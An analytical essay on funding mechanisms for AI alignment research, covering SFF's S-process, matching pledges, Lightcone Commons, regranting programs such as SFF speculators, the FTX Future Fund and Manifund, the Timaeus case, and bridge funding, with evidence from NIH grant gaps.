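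Tallinn doesn't choose evaluators entirely at random, which lowers the risk that a researcher loses a supporter between rounds. In 2021 he looked for a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning people. Zvi has served in four rounds, including the last three annual ones. A researcher backed by an evaluator who returns this often is fairly safe until that evaluator leaves or changes their mind.

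Funding for alignment theory would depend less on chance if SFF ran a separate round for it. SFF ran a round on a single technical agenda in 2024, for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms built into AI chips to enforce agreed limits on how people use the chips. It had planned to distribute $1–4 million in that round and later expected to distribute $4.1 million. The hard part of a round for alignment theory would be finding enough recommenders who can follow the mathematics but haven't applied for the money themselves.

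### Golden tickets

Some science funders protect minority opinions more simply, by giving each reviewer a "golden ticket" that funds one proposal whatever the rest of the panel thinks. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has used this rule in its Villum Experiment program for unconventional research, and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany gave jurors a similar "wild card" in its program for risky ideas.

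A funder can add a golden ticket to an ordinary review panel without software. The reviewer doesn't have to put numbers on anything, and a limit of one ticket prevents one enthusiast from taking over the budget. But the ticket pays for one whole proposal, so a reviewer who thinks an agenda needs modest support for three people has to choose one of them. In the S-process, the reviewer could partly fund all three.

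Golden tickets should help most when reviewers on average mark down unusual ideas, as Boudreau and colleagues found in their medical research competition. This is a reason to try them, but it doesn't show that they lead to better research, and testing that would take a long time. Suppose one in 20 ordinary projects turns out to be outstanding, compared with one in ten chosen by golden ticket. A researcher would need about 430 projects of each kind for a good chance of detecting the difference. A foundation with ten reviewers, each using one ticket a year, would take 43 years to fund 430 golden-ticket projects.

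Any attempt to measure whether the S-process picks better alignment research has the same problem, and people also disagree about which alignment research has succeeded.

### Matching pledges

In 2025, SFF began making some of its recommendations as matching pledges, which pay out only as the recipient raises money from other donors. It made 29 such pledges, worth $8.83 million in total. Matching pledges made up $1,392,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000 recommendation and $994,000 of PIBBSS's $1,014,000 recommendation.

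Applicants choose whether to ask for a pledge, and they set the deadline and the matching rate. The rate can be from 0.25 to 4, so SFF pays between 25 cents and four dollars for each outside dollar. Applicants who accept a pledge get a boost in the S-process, because the software counts the outside money they would have to raise as part of the grant's effect.

The rate matters a great deal to a group with few donors. Suppose a group has a $200,000 pledge from SFF but can raise only $50,000 from other donors. It collects $50,000 from SFF at a rate of 1 and the full $200,000 at a rate of 4. A group can therefore protect itself by choosing a high rate, but it then brings in less outside money, so it presumably gets a smaller boost. The highest rate chosen in 2025 was 3, by the Flourishing Future Foundation.

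At the other extreme, FAR AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI chose 0.25, so they need about $2.9 million and $2.8 million respectively from other donors to collect their full pledges. Only an organization with other large supporters can take that offer. If those supporters would have given anyway, the pledge brings no new money into the field, and the boost favors applicants who already raise money well. Across all 29 pledges, recipients need about $15.4 million from other donors to collect SFF's $8.83 million.

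None of the seven theoretical grants above included a matching pledge, so the recipients don't have to raise anything to collect the money, but they also didn't get the boost that comes with a pledge. Timaeus took a pledge for $206,000 at a rate of 0.75. To collect it in full, Timaeus needs to raise about $275,000 from other donors by the end of September 2026, which is nearly as much as SFF's whole recommendation.

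A pledge can help a neglected group by giving donors a reason to look at it. SFF wants pledges to make its grantees less dependent on SFF, and dependence on one funder is a problem for these researchers. But donors have to hear about the group first. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) is a guide for donors with a separate section for mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations. A year later, Zvi wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (2026) that he hadn't had time to update it. Agendas that rely on a few public advocates can easily lose donors' attention.

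For a group with almost no other donors, a small unconditional grant is usually safer than a larger matching pledge. A pledge works better when the group already has some supporters who are likely to give more if SFF matches them.

MIRI had such supporters, but it isn't clear how much of SFF's matching pledge it collected, because SFF's list gives the amounts pledged, not the amounts paid. MIRI had until the end of 2025 to raise the money. Partway through its December fundraiser, it had raised about $1.2 million, roughly half of it matching money from SFF. MIRI had told donors that SFF would match $1.6 million, which was about $0.2 million more than the listed pledge and roughly the whole amount SFF had recommended for MIRI. That recommendation consisted of the pledge and a $215,000 speculation grant, SFF's fast early grant, that MIRI had already been awarded. SFF made some speculation grants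 conditional on matching too, which probably explains the extra $0.2 million.

### Complaints from the 2026 round

In 2026, SFF again planned a Main Track with six recommenders and two smaller tracks with three each. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* promised recommendations for all three tracks in September and payment by the end of the year. Before then, a first-time recommender had published a long list of complaints, *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026).

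Most of the complaints are about time. SFF told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work. It asked them to spend one of those hours skimming 150 to 200 applications and rating their interest in each, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. They also had to give an opinion on at least 50, which allows at most 36 minutes for each, even if they spent all 30 hours on them. The recommender doesn't think they read any application in full.

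A recommender can't learn a theory of agency in 36 minutes. Recommenders who already know the agenda can still support it, but an applicant with unfamiliar ideas has little chance of persuading a new one. Zvi writes in his 2025 guide that he spent well over the required hours in the two previous rounds and still had to rely heavily on heuristics.

The recommender also found that some colleagues' curves didn't match their opinions. One experienced person had set every curve to reach zero by $1.7 million, then raised some when challenged. The rules for matching pledges came at the very end, and the recommender suspects several people left those settings at their defaults. A mistake in a curve directly affects the grants, so the precision of the final amounts can be misleading.

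The recommender also thought the panel paid too little attention to applicants' runway and to whether Good Ventures would fund the work anyway, partly because the software doesn't make either obvious. This matters particularly for neglected agendas, because an agenda that no other large funder supports should gain when recommenders consider these factors. If they don't, SFF's money is more likely to go to groups that could have raised it elsewhere.

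In the comments, the head of the organization that runs SFF corrected some details. Recommenders only had to skim the full list, he wrote, and could use tools in the software to divide up the closer work. The number of proposals had risen from about 120 in 2025 to about 200, but the required workload was otherwise the same. He also defended the long application form, which the recommender had called exceptionally annoying, by arguing that a shorter one would attract more low-effort applications.

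The recommender still guessed that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better process could achieve with the same money, and thought SFF did substantially more good than harm. Zvi, who was in the same round, thought the specific criticisms were valid but remained positive overall. He said there were now far more good opportunities than money, which makes a rushed panel's mistakes matter more.

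Both writers hoped a new platform run by Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the S-process, would bring improvements. Zvi agreed to be one of its evaluators, so he has some stake in its success.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, run by Lightcone Infrastructure, opens a version of the S-process to many funders at once. Each evaluator submits an order of priority for spending, and each funder can follow chosen evaluators, fund organizations directly, or do both. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets.

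Suppose one funder has $1 million and would give a project up to $40,000, while another has $3 million and would give it up to $100,000. They share the first $40,000, with the smaller funder paying $10,000 and the larger one $30,000. The larger funder pays the remaining $60,000.

This could help a neglected agenda because an evaluator who understands it needs only one funder's trust, and that funder doesn't have to be Tallinn. It could also let Dustin Moskovitz's money reach an agenda that Coefficient Giving's staff had declined to support, since the platform's organizers expected before the first round that he and Tallinn would be among the largest participants.

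Unlike SFF's recommenders, who have to look at every application, evaluators on Lightcone Commons can also specialize. A learning theorist could assess ten proposals in learning theory and ignore the rest. Zvi planned to skip applications outside the areas he cares about. But if no evaluator specializes in an agenda, its applications may get no serious reading.

The way evaluators are paid could discourage them from assessing neglected agendas. They receive 2 percent of the money that moves on their advice, and the platform takes another 3 percent. An evaluator who directs $140,000 to CORAL, the amount SFF recommended in 2025, would earn $2,800. One who directs $5 million to a large laboratory would earn $100,000, possibly for less work. Unless a funder pays them separately, people who evaluate obscure mathematics will mostly have to do it because they care about it.

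Applicants to the platform answer only four questions. It plans a round every three months, so a researcher who just misses one can try again then instead of waiting a year. The platform drops SFF's special treatment of matching pledges and leaves evaluators to judge whether a match makes a grant more worthwhile. Zvi expected the first round to distribute about $20 million, and Lightcone Commons has since decided those grants and published a report on them.

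Funders can join or leave at any time and don't commit money in advance. This probably brings in donors who wouldn't otherwise join, but it also means a researcher funded in one round can't count on the same funders in the next.

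## Regranting to individuals with their own budgets

Even with the S-process, researchers have to wait for a round and hope that someone on the panel supports their work. In regranting, a funder instead gives an individual, called a regrantor, a budget and the authority to make grants from it. The regrantor can back a project after a single conversation, without a panel.

The funder still picks the regrantors, so it has to judge people instead of research. That can be easier, because a funder that can't follow a theory of agency may know a mathematician who can. But if the funder picks only people who share its views, their grants will be much like its own.

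### Why one person might fund what a foundation won't

Regrantors often know things that a foundation's staff don't, because they have supervised a student or watched a colleague work for a year. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. If so, a funder should give small budgets to many people, since a regrantor's second $100,000 may be no better than a professional's.

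Small budgets also make small grants worth the time it takes to evaluate them. Someone with $100,000 to give can sensibly spend a day on a $10,000 request, but a grantmaker responsible for $30 million a year can't. In October 2023, a Manifund regrantor, Joel Becker, paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. Long would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million.

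Regrantors don't have to agree with one another to fund an agenda. Suppose a funder has 40 regrantors, and each has a 5 percent chance of wanting to support a given agenda. If their opinions are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will support it. The same calculation applies to a harmful proposal that each regrantor has a 5 percent chance of supporting by mistake, so funders usually check grants before paying them.

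Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small field, where the people who understand an agenda have usually taught, worked with or befriended the people working on it. A funder that banned all grants involving such conflicts would lose much of the local knowledge it wanted. In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, one regrantor accepts mild conflicts, such as friendship or past collaboration, and is willing to fund projects that would look weird to outsiders. Manifund's regrantors can disclose conflicts in the public comments on a grant. For example, when Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, she noted that her employer was working with it on new projects.

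### SFF's speculation grants

In 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) chose about 20 volunteers, now called speculators, and gave them about $4 million to direct between them. By February 2025, SFF had about 40 speculators with a combined budget of about $20 million, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025). A speculator typically has $400,000. The speculators include Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who know agent foundations well despite their later doubts about it.

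A speculator can approve a grant within a week of the request. The applicant still has to complete SFF's full application, because the recommenders in the next S-process round will evaluate the same work.

SFF subtracts any speculation grant an applicant has already received from the total the round recommends, and pays the remainder, if any. John Wentworth had a speculation grant of $200,000 in the 2025 round and a recommendation of $258,000, so SFF owed him another $58,000. James Payor had a speculation grant of $210,000 and a recommendation of $202,000, so SFF owed him nothing more, but he could keep the extra $8,000. An unsympathetic panel therefore can't reduce an applicant's total below the speculation grant.

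In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results, seven recipients had received more in advance than the panel recommended. The excess totaled $590,000, including $150,000 to the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute. This total leaves out any applicants who received a speculation grant and then no recommendation. In 2023, the fund reported $2.51 million beyond what the S-process had recommended, though that included a grant Jaan Tallinn made to MIT on his own.

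Speculation grants had already supplied about 37 percent of the $1.67 million that SFF recommended in 2025 for agent foundations and related research, compared with 21 percent of the round as a whole. Most of that early money went to Wentworth, Payor and David Lorell. The panel also valued their work, so the grants mainly got them the money sooner.

### How a speculator's budget changes

SFF adjusts each speculator's budget according to what the next panel thinks of their grants. It calls the adjustment an "impact future", by analogy with a financial contract that pays out later. The speculator never receives any money personally, and the budget is a spreadsheet entry that records how much SFF plans to follow their suggestions.

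In SFF's own example, a speculator called Alice has $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute, leaving her with $150,000. In the next round, SFF uses the recommenders' curves to value that grant. The most valuable dollar in the round counts as $1 and every other dollar as $1 or less, so a $50,000 grant can be valued at no more than $50,000. The recommenders value Alice's grant at $33,000. Tallinn has set aside enough to settle grants at three times their assessed value, so Alice receives $99,000 and her budget becomes $249,000.

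If the panel had valued the same grant at only $5,000, it would have settled at $15,000, leaving Alice with $165,000.

| Panel's value for a $50,000 grant | Settlement at three times that value | Alice's new budget |
|---|---|---|
| $33,000 | $99,000 | $249,000 |
| $16,667 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| $5,000 | $15,000 | $165,000 |
| $0 | $0 | $150,000 |

The multiple varies because Tallinn chooses a total for all settlements, and the software divides it among the grants in proportion to their assessed value. If that total equaled what the speculators had spent, a speculator would gain only when the panel valued their grant more per dollar than the average speculation grant.

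Speculators who want larger budgets therefore have reason to fund what they expect the next panel to like, which makes the tool less useful for agendas the panel undervalues. Suppose a speculator spends everything on work that the panel values at 10 cents per dollar. At a multiple of three, each dollar spent brings back 30 cents, so a $200,000 budget can support about $286,000 of grants over all future rounds. By contrast, a speculator whose grants do as well as Alice's first one would nearly double their budget every round, so over time SFF moves money toward speculators who agree with its recommenders.

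The Survival and Flourishing Fund explicitly allows speculators to ignore this incentive and spend their whole budgets on work the S-process is unlikely to value. Some may do so because they care more about an agenda than about keeping their budgets. They can give the agenda substantial funding once, but they can't support it for years unless the panel comes to value it.

The strength of the incentive also depends on who sits on the panel. At least five of the 2025 recommenders were also speculators. SFF excludes recommenders' opinions when it values their own speculation grants. But if the speculator is the only panelist who understands an agenda, panelists who don't understand it will judge the grant's value. SFF could ask outside specialists to value such grants, or exempt part of each budget from settlement.

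A commenter on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's forum announcement raised a different problem. If a grant's assessed value can't fall below zero, a speculator is penalized no more for a harmful grant than for a useless one. A speculator might then fund something with a 10 percent chance of being judged excellent, even if it would do more harm than good on average.

### Speculators as gatekeepers

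An applicant needs a speculation grant to be guaranteed a place in an S-process round, and most applications evaluated in past rounds had one. In 2025, 82 of the 88 listed recommendations had one. According to a comment on the Lightcone Commons announcement, recommenders can admit an application without one, but whoever admits it has to evaluate it.

About a quarter of the speculation grants in the 2025 list were for $20,000 or less. These probably helped most by getting the applicant into the round. The Eisenstat Research Program received $20,000 in advance, then a recommendation for $593,000 in the round. A researcher with a neglected agenda has to persuade only one of 40 speculators, which is fairly easy if they can get a speculator's attention.

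Individuals with their own grant budgets don't necessarily fund alignment theory. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* lists 24 grants worth about $1.7 million and says that individuals chose them, so the grants may not match the fund's long-term vision. Eight supported education in mathematics, science or coding, and one went to a cave exploration society.

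Lightcone Commons dropped the requirement for a speculation grant. In its version of regranting, a funder can give a "direct grantor" a budget for immediate grants. If the grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 allocated to that project in the next round refills the grantor's budget. The budget doesn't grow by default, but the platform encourages funders to reward grants that turn out well and to refund part of those that narrowly miss.

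A direct grantor still loses money when it backs work that the round rejects, but a funder who wants to support an obscure agenda can choose grantors for that purpose. When a larger funder is likely to pay eventually, repayment also removes a reason for the grantor to hold back, since it can give the money early and recover it.

### The FTX Future Fund's experiment

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency company, tried regranting on a much larger scale in 2022. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) explained that the fund chose regranting because large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. The program began with about 20 regrantors in February and grew to more than 100 in April. The fund set aside more than $100 million for six months, with individual budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars.

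The fund's staff screened each proposed grant mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based on the amount and quality of their grantmaking, and partly on whether it later supported the projects they had started. This gave regrantors, like SFF's speculators, a reason to predict what another funder would want to support.

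The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that by mid-June its regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. The 110 that were under $50,000 totaled only about $2 million, while eleven grants of $500,000 or more made up about three quarters of the total. About $11 million went to AI, including $5 million for Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. More than half of the regrantors hadn't made any grants.

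The fund was pleased with the results so far. It thought it wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the projects. Its staff spent less than half as much time per dollar as they had on an open call for applications, though that comparison leaves out the regrantors' time. The fund said it was too early to tell whether the new projects would succeed.

The FTX Future Fund also estimated that it would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the grants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantors. It offered this as evidence that the regrantors weren't wasting money. The estimate also means that deference changed the decision on only about $6 million of grants, so regrantors were mostly finding projects that the staff liked once they heard about them.

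Regranting helps an agenda nobody at the foundation has heard of. It does much less for agent foundations, which the main funders know about and mostly doubt. The fund's $1.5 million grant for alignment theory at Cornell University came through the open call.

The fund planned to review the program more systematically in October. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*, the fund shut down in November 2022 when FTX collapsed, so its published assessment covers only the program's first few months.

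### Manifund from 2023 to 2026

When Manifund started its regranting program in 2023, with about $2 million for six months, it credited the Future Fund with pioneering the model. Manifund published the grants, along with the project descriptions and the regrantors' reasons. This makes conflicts of interest easier to spot and gives researchers an endorsement they can show to other funders. It may also discourage regrantors from backing projects they would be embarrassed to defend.

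Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports that 22 regrantors have made 331 grants, worth $5.1 million in total, to 201 projects since the program began. In the cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, regrantors made 146 grants worth $2.0 million, an average of about $14,000 per grant.

The largest sum in that cycle, $365,000 from five regrantors, went to Forethought, which studies how to handle the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. Forethought was already known to funders, having received an SFF recommendation the year before. But individual regrantors also supported stranger work. Thomas Larsen gave $80,000 of his $100,000 in grants to two projects. One concerned acausal interactions, in which agents that can't affect each other still take account of each other's likely decisions. The other was called "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models". Two other regrantors also contributed,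 bringing the total for the two projects to $120,000, or 6 percent of the cycle's grants.

Manifund wants to raise $5 million for 2026, enough to give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and another 20 people $50,000 each to start with. It also wants employees of AI companies to pay for part of their own regranting budgets. Many of its best regrantors have worked at such companies, and they now personally have more money. They may know technical work well, but those who work on current models all day won't necessarily look for research that doesn't start from those models.

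### How Timaeus got started

The best argument for regranting to a neglected agenda is how developmental interpretability started. In 2023, Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues posted a proposal on Manifund for six months of research into whether neural networks develop their internal structure through sudden changes during training, called phase transitions, and whether researchers could detect them. They planned to start with small models whose internal structure researchers already partly understood. They had applied to SFF and another funder but had not yet secured any money.

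The team had run a conference on singular learning theory and alignment, which about 140 people attended online and 40 in person. One member, Daniel Murfet, was a professor with dozens of papers in related fields. In its proposal, the team defined success as finding out whether the agenda was worth pursuing.

Four regrantors gave $143,200. Evan Hubinger, the main regrantor, had mentored Hoogland in the MATS training program, so he knew more about Hoogland than a stranger could learn from the application. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, calls this the sweet spot for regranting, because donors can use an expert's private knowledge of other people. The mentoring relationship is also a mild conflict of interest.

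| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 |
| Late 2023 | SFF | About $455,000 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving, under its old or new name | $2 million and $1.5 million |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $160 million |

Hoogland's team announced Timaeus in October 2023. In 2024, Timaeus applied to Manifund again with *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. It said the first project had validated the approach and asked for money to extend its runway from six months to about a year, so the first regrant hadn't given the group much financial security. Timaeus received more funding from Manifund and SFF that year, and in 2026 its researchers joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to form Resolution.

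By 2025, Timaeus and its collaborators had published many papers on developmental interpretability, held a conference and given talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Richardson concludes that the agenda has proved worthwhile, though he says he isn't well placed to judge its chances. Resolution calls it one of the few alignment agendas to connect pure theory with applications to models with billions of parameters. It adds that the theory may show when to intervene in training but not what behavior to aim for. Neither opinion is independent, since Richardson worked for Manifund and Timaeus staff helped found Resolution.

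The effect of the first $143,200 is harder to estimate. Hoogland says the team started months earlier because of it, and he is fairly sure the public endorsements helped with later fundraising. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have received the other money anyway. On that view, the regrantors' money gave Timaeus an earlier start and some protection in case SFF turned it down, which is still a good result for the amount spent.

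Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) makes a much bigger claim by treating the grants as investments in a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. At that rate, the regrantors' stake would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole program had cost.

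The result depends heavily on the assumption that Timaeus deserves 20 percent of the credit. If it deserves less than about 14 percent, its imagined return no longer covers the program's cost. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* states that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs. Counting only the $108 million base lowers the stake to about $5.2 million, even at 20 percent.

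The comparison with a startup is also misleading, because a later investor in a startup pays for a share of expected profits. Coefficient Giving's $160 million is money that Resolution will spend, and nobody yet knows what alignment research it will buy. The calculation shows that regrantors found a team that a large funder later wanted to support. Resolution plans to regrant a small part of its base grant to alignment researchers elsewhere, so the original regrants may indirectly help other agendas.

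### Regrants that did less well

Regrants that led nowhere are much harder to find out about. Richardson's review discusses three regrants that seemed poor fits for the program, though Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen stressed that he wasn't calling them bad grants. The research organization Epoch AI received $200,000 for a confidential benchmark, which Richardson feared might speed up AI development. SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, received $100,000, but Richardson thought it might be growing faster than its leaders could manage. The regrantor who made that grant still defended it.

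The third was $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks for a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, where he was executive director. Richardson liked the publication but pointed out that donors could have supported it directly. Hendrycks objected to its inclusion because it was only weeks old, and suggested judging a similar earlier grant he had made to a benchmark for hazardous knowledge. Manifund now lists that $190,000 grant among its best. A grant with a conflict of interest can therefore still be good, but a regrantor who funds their own organization isn't helping the donor discover anything.

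Chen noticed that all three were large grants to established groups by a single busy regrantor. Richardson would have preferred several regrantors to share the Epoch grant, as they did with Timaeus, because their agreement is further evidence that a project is good. But if a funder requires several regrantors to share every grant, each project again depends on their agreement. Requiring this only for large grants would leave regrantors free to take small risks alone.

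None of the three cases is a plain failure, such as a researcher who found nothing after six months of work, though there must be some among more than 300 grants. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the program's value, because most of the good in this kind of giving comes from rare successes. It used an AI model to rank its past regrants and presented six of the top eight. A program can be worthwhile even if most of its grants fail, but donors need to know how many failures they are paying for and whether another funder would have found the same successes.

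### What a fair evaluation would need

An evaluator should start with every regrant from a fixed period, such as Manifund's first six months, rather than only the famous ones. People outside the program should then judge the research without knowing how much money each project raised later. Later funding is a poor measure of research quality because a regrantor's public praise can help attract it.

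The evaluator also needs to know what would have happened without the regrants. They could follow projects that regrantors seriously considered but didn't fund, but assigning budgets by lottery would be better. The Future Fund partly randomized who received a budget and who could only recommend grants. Comparing the two groups' choices a few years later could have shown what the extra authority achieved.

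Even a careful comparison may be inconclusive if the value comes from very rare successes. Suppose each project has a one in 200 chance of doing as well as Timaeus. A program that backs 200 projects then has a 37 percent chance of having no such success, so two equally good programs could easily have very different results. An evaluator would have to combine results from several programs, or measure something more common, such as whether a project answered its original question.

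A funder can find out within about a year whether regranting reaches neglected agendas. Before each grant, the regrantor could record which other funders had seen the proposal, what they had decided, and whether any of them was likely to fund it within a year. The funder could check those predictions a year later and see how much of the money had gone to work that nobody else would fund.

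## Bridge funding between grants

Most regrants are small, so a researcher who receives one soon needs more money. Bridge funding covers the months between one grant and the next expected one. The sums are modest, but without them a researcher may take another job before the next grant arrives.

### How a gap opens

A funding gap can open even when a funder renews its support. Many funders take applications only at certain times of year, decisions can come late, and payment may take months more. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) closed applications for its main round on 22 April and planned to pay between September and the end of the year. Someone who applied on the last day would wait roughly five to eight months to be paid. Applicants to the theme rounds could wait until the end of March 2027, four months after learning that their application had succeeded.

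Suppose a researcher spends $8,000 a month, has three months' savings, and applies to SFF just as their current grant ends. A round takes six to eight months, so they face three to five months without money. Covering that gap would cost $24,000 to $40,000.

| Savings when the grant ends | Cost of the gap if the round takes six months | Cost if it takes eight months |
|---|---|---|
| None | $48,000 | $64,000 |
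| Three months | $24,000 | $40,000 |
| Six months | $0 | $16,000 |

A researcher who misses the deadline may wait much longer, because SFF holds late applications for its next round. SFF's speculation grants can cover the wait, since most recipients get their money within a month of approval. But a small grant of $20,000 would last this researcher only two and a half months.

Funding gaps do the most damage to groups of one or two people, the usual size on a neglected agenda. An organization with five grants can cover a gap by moving salaries from one grant to another, and MIRI can draw on its reserves, but a lone researcher usually has only one grant and their savings.

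University researchers may also get help from their employer, an option that independent alignment researchers don't have. American academic medical centers spend about 50 cents of their own money on research for every dollar from outside sponsors, according to an estimate cited in *Results of a portfolio approach to intramural research funding* (Swaminathan, David and colleagues, 2020). About a tenth of those 50 cents goes directly to investigators as bridge funding or internal grants.

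### After the FTX collapse

A gap can also open because the funder fails. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the leaders of its Future Fund resigned together and said they expected the fund to be unable to honor many of its grants (Fortune, 2022). MIRI's signed grant survived the loss of a co-funder in 2020 only because Open Philanthropy could still pay.

Even grantees with Future Fund money in the bank weren't sure they could spend it, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes reclaim money it has given away. Commenters on Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* asked whether it would insure grantees against such claims, which might be cheaper than replacing the money. A staff member replied that Open Philanthropy didn't expect to. Another commenter pointed out that people are more likely to sue someone who is insured.

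At the same time, Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, paused most new "longtermist" commitments, a category that covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it promised to honor existing commitments and to pay for whatever its core grantees needed to avoid serious disruption. It also said it would make some urgent grants, especially small ones, that seemed highly likely to meet a higher standard. A bridge grant for someone working on a neglected agenda would have been small enough, but few such proposals would have seemed highly likely to meet that standard.

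Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, announced on 30 January 2023 that the pause had ended. It had stopped applying about a month earlier, so applicants who relied on public announcements waited about a month longer than necessary.

The standard for grants stayed higher after the pause ended. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) explained that staff had ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months and worked out which ones they would still make. About 40 percent of the money would have qualified outright, and another 30 percent only under certain conditions, such as the grant being quick to investigate. Small theoretical projects, which are slow to assess, would often fail that condition.

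Karnofsky stressed that the grants below the new bar weren't necessarily bad. The bar had risen because other funding had disappeared while the number of good applicants had grown. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets had also lost almost half their value during 2022. Researchers therefore needed bridge funding just when its most likely provider had less to give. A bridge fund can help in a crisis like this only if it already has the money and doesn't depend on the same fortunes.

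After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had lost money or wanted to set aside what they had received. One applicant said the instructions were to submit the old proposal and not write anything new. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within six weeks, or sooner in urgent cases. It judged applications by its usual standard and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction, but it gave some weight to stability and continuity. Within about two weeks of the collapse, others had announced an emergency fund, a crowdfunding campaign and a job-matching service.

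It's unclear how many people these efforts helped. Berger's review mentions Open Philanthropy's program but doesn't give the number of grants. Open Philanthropy reported $753,162 for the career transition plans of "a number of" affected individuals, and listed grants to organizations separately. Career transition money can help a person without keeping their agenda going, since some recipients presumably used it to move into other work.

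### Fast funders since 2023

In 2023, Lightcone Infrastructure tried to shorten the wait with Lightspeed Grants, a funding round with an initial budget of $5 million, paid for mainly by Jaan Tallinn. Applications were meant to take one or two hours. Individuals could apply without a charity to receive the grant for them, and Lightspeed would arrange one if necessary. It promised most applicants an answer within 60 days, and those who needed money urgently could ask for one within 14 days.

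Oliver Habryka, who launched the round, blamed long waits partly on what he called "donor-chicken", where each donor holds back to see whether another will pay first. Lightspeed's software was designed to prevent this. If four evaluators each offered to cover the same $1,000 for an organization, the organization received $1,000 and each evaluator got $750 back to spend elsewhere. Evaluators could therefore support a project immediately without worrying about duplicating each other's funding.

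Habryka also thought waiting discouraged small experiments. A researcher might spend a month testing an idea, get a promising result, and then wait several months for more funding. That delay matters less to a large organization, whose staff can work on other things in the meantime.

Applicants submitted about 600 requests, with default amounts totaling around $150 million. One evaluator found $15–20 million of grants that would have met the usual standard of earlier SFF and Long-Term Future Fund rounds, and guessed that more time would have turned up another $5–10 million. The evaluator expected the round to distribute only $5–10 million, leaving many good proposals unfunded.

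These figures show strong demand for fast money, but not how many applicants needed bridge funding. The average request was about $250,000, several times the cost of the gap in the example. A few very large requests raised that average, but many applicants must still have wanted to start or expand a project.

Researchers still have trouble finding small, quick grants in 2026. Delays at the Long-Term Future Fund are especially harmful because many of its applicants are individuals, who have the least to fall back on.

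Some faster alternatives have appeared. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, began making fast grants in 2026 and planned to increase them to about $4 million. Manifund can pay within days if a regrantor is interested. Lightcone Commons scheduled two months between its first application deadline and its recommendations, much less than an SFF round takes. The researcher in the example, who has three months' savings, could just about wait that long if the deadline fell soon after their grant ended and payment was quick.

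But many of these grants are for new people and new projects. Someone in the third year of a slow theoretical agenda may find it easier to get money for a new idea than for four more months of work on that agenda.

### What interrupted grants did to American labs

The best evidence on funding gaps comes from biomedical research in the United States. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied R01 grants, the main research grants of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). An R01 usually lasts four or five years, after which the head of the laboratory can apply to renew it. The study included only grants that the NIH renewed, so every gap in it was temporary.

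More than 20 percent of the NIH grants renewed between 2005 and 2018 had a funding gap of over 30 days, and half of those gaps lasted at least 88 days. Some gaps arose because the US government often passes its budget late, which leaves the NIH unsure how much it can spend. Others arose because applicants had to revise and resubmit, and each resubmission raised the chance of a gap by about 12 percentage points.

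Tham and colleagues used university payroll records to identify who worked in each laboratory, then linked those people to tax and census data. They compared how employment and pay changed after the old grant expired in laboratories with and without a funding gap. Their sample had about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with a single R01, and about 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories with several.

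In laboratories with one R01, a funding gap made people 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, and the effect lasted at least five years. In laboratories without a gap, the share of people with no American job rose from about 4 percent just before the grant expired to about 12 percent five years later. Among people who kept working in the United States, those whose funding had been interrupted earned 20 percent less than those whose funding had continued.

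| Group | Increase in the chance of having no US job after a gap |
|---|---|
| Everyone in single-R01 laboratories | 3.0 points |
| Postdocs and graduate students | 6.1 points |
| Faculty | 0.3 points (not statistically significant) |
| Everyone in laboratories with several R01s | No detectable increase |

About half of the people who dropped out of US employment because of a funding gap seem to have left the country. Most also published less than before, so they hadn't simply moved their research abroad.

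The NIH didn't assign gaps at random, and weaker laboratories might be more likely both to have their renewals delayed and to lose staff. But the laboratories with gaps had published slightly more beforehand than those without, and the results held when Tham and colleagues adjusted for the number of resubmissions. Laboratories with several R01s showed no effect, which also supports their interpretation, because if delayed laboratories were generally weaker, the effect should have appeared there too.

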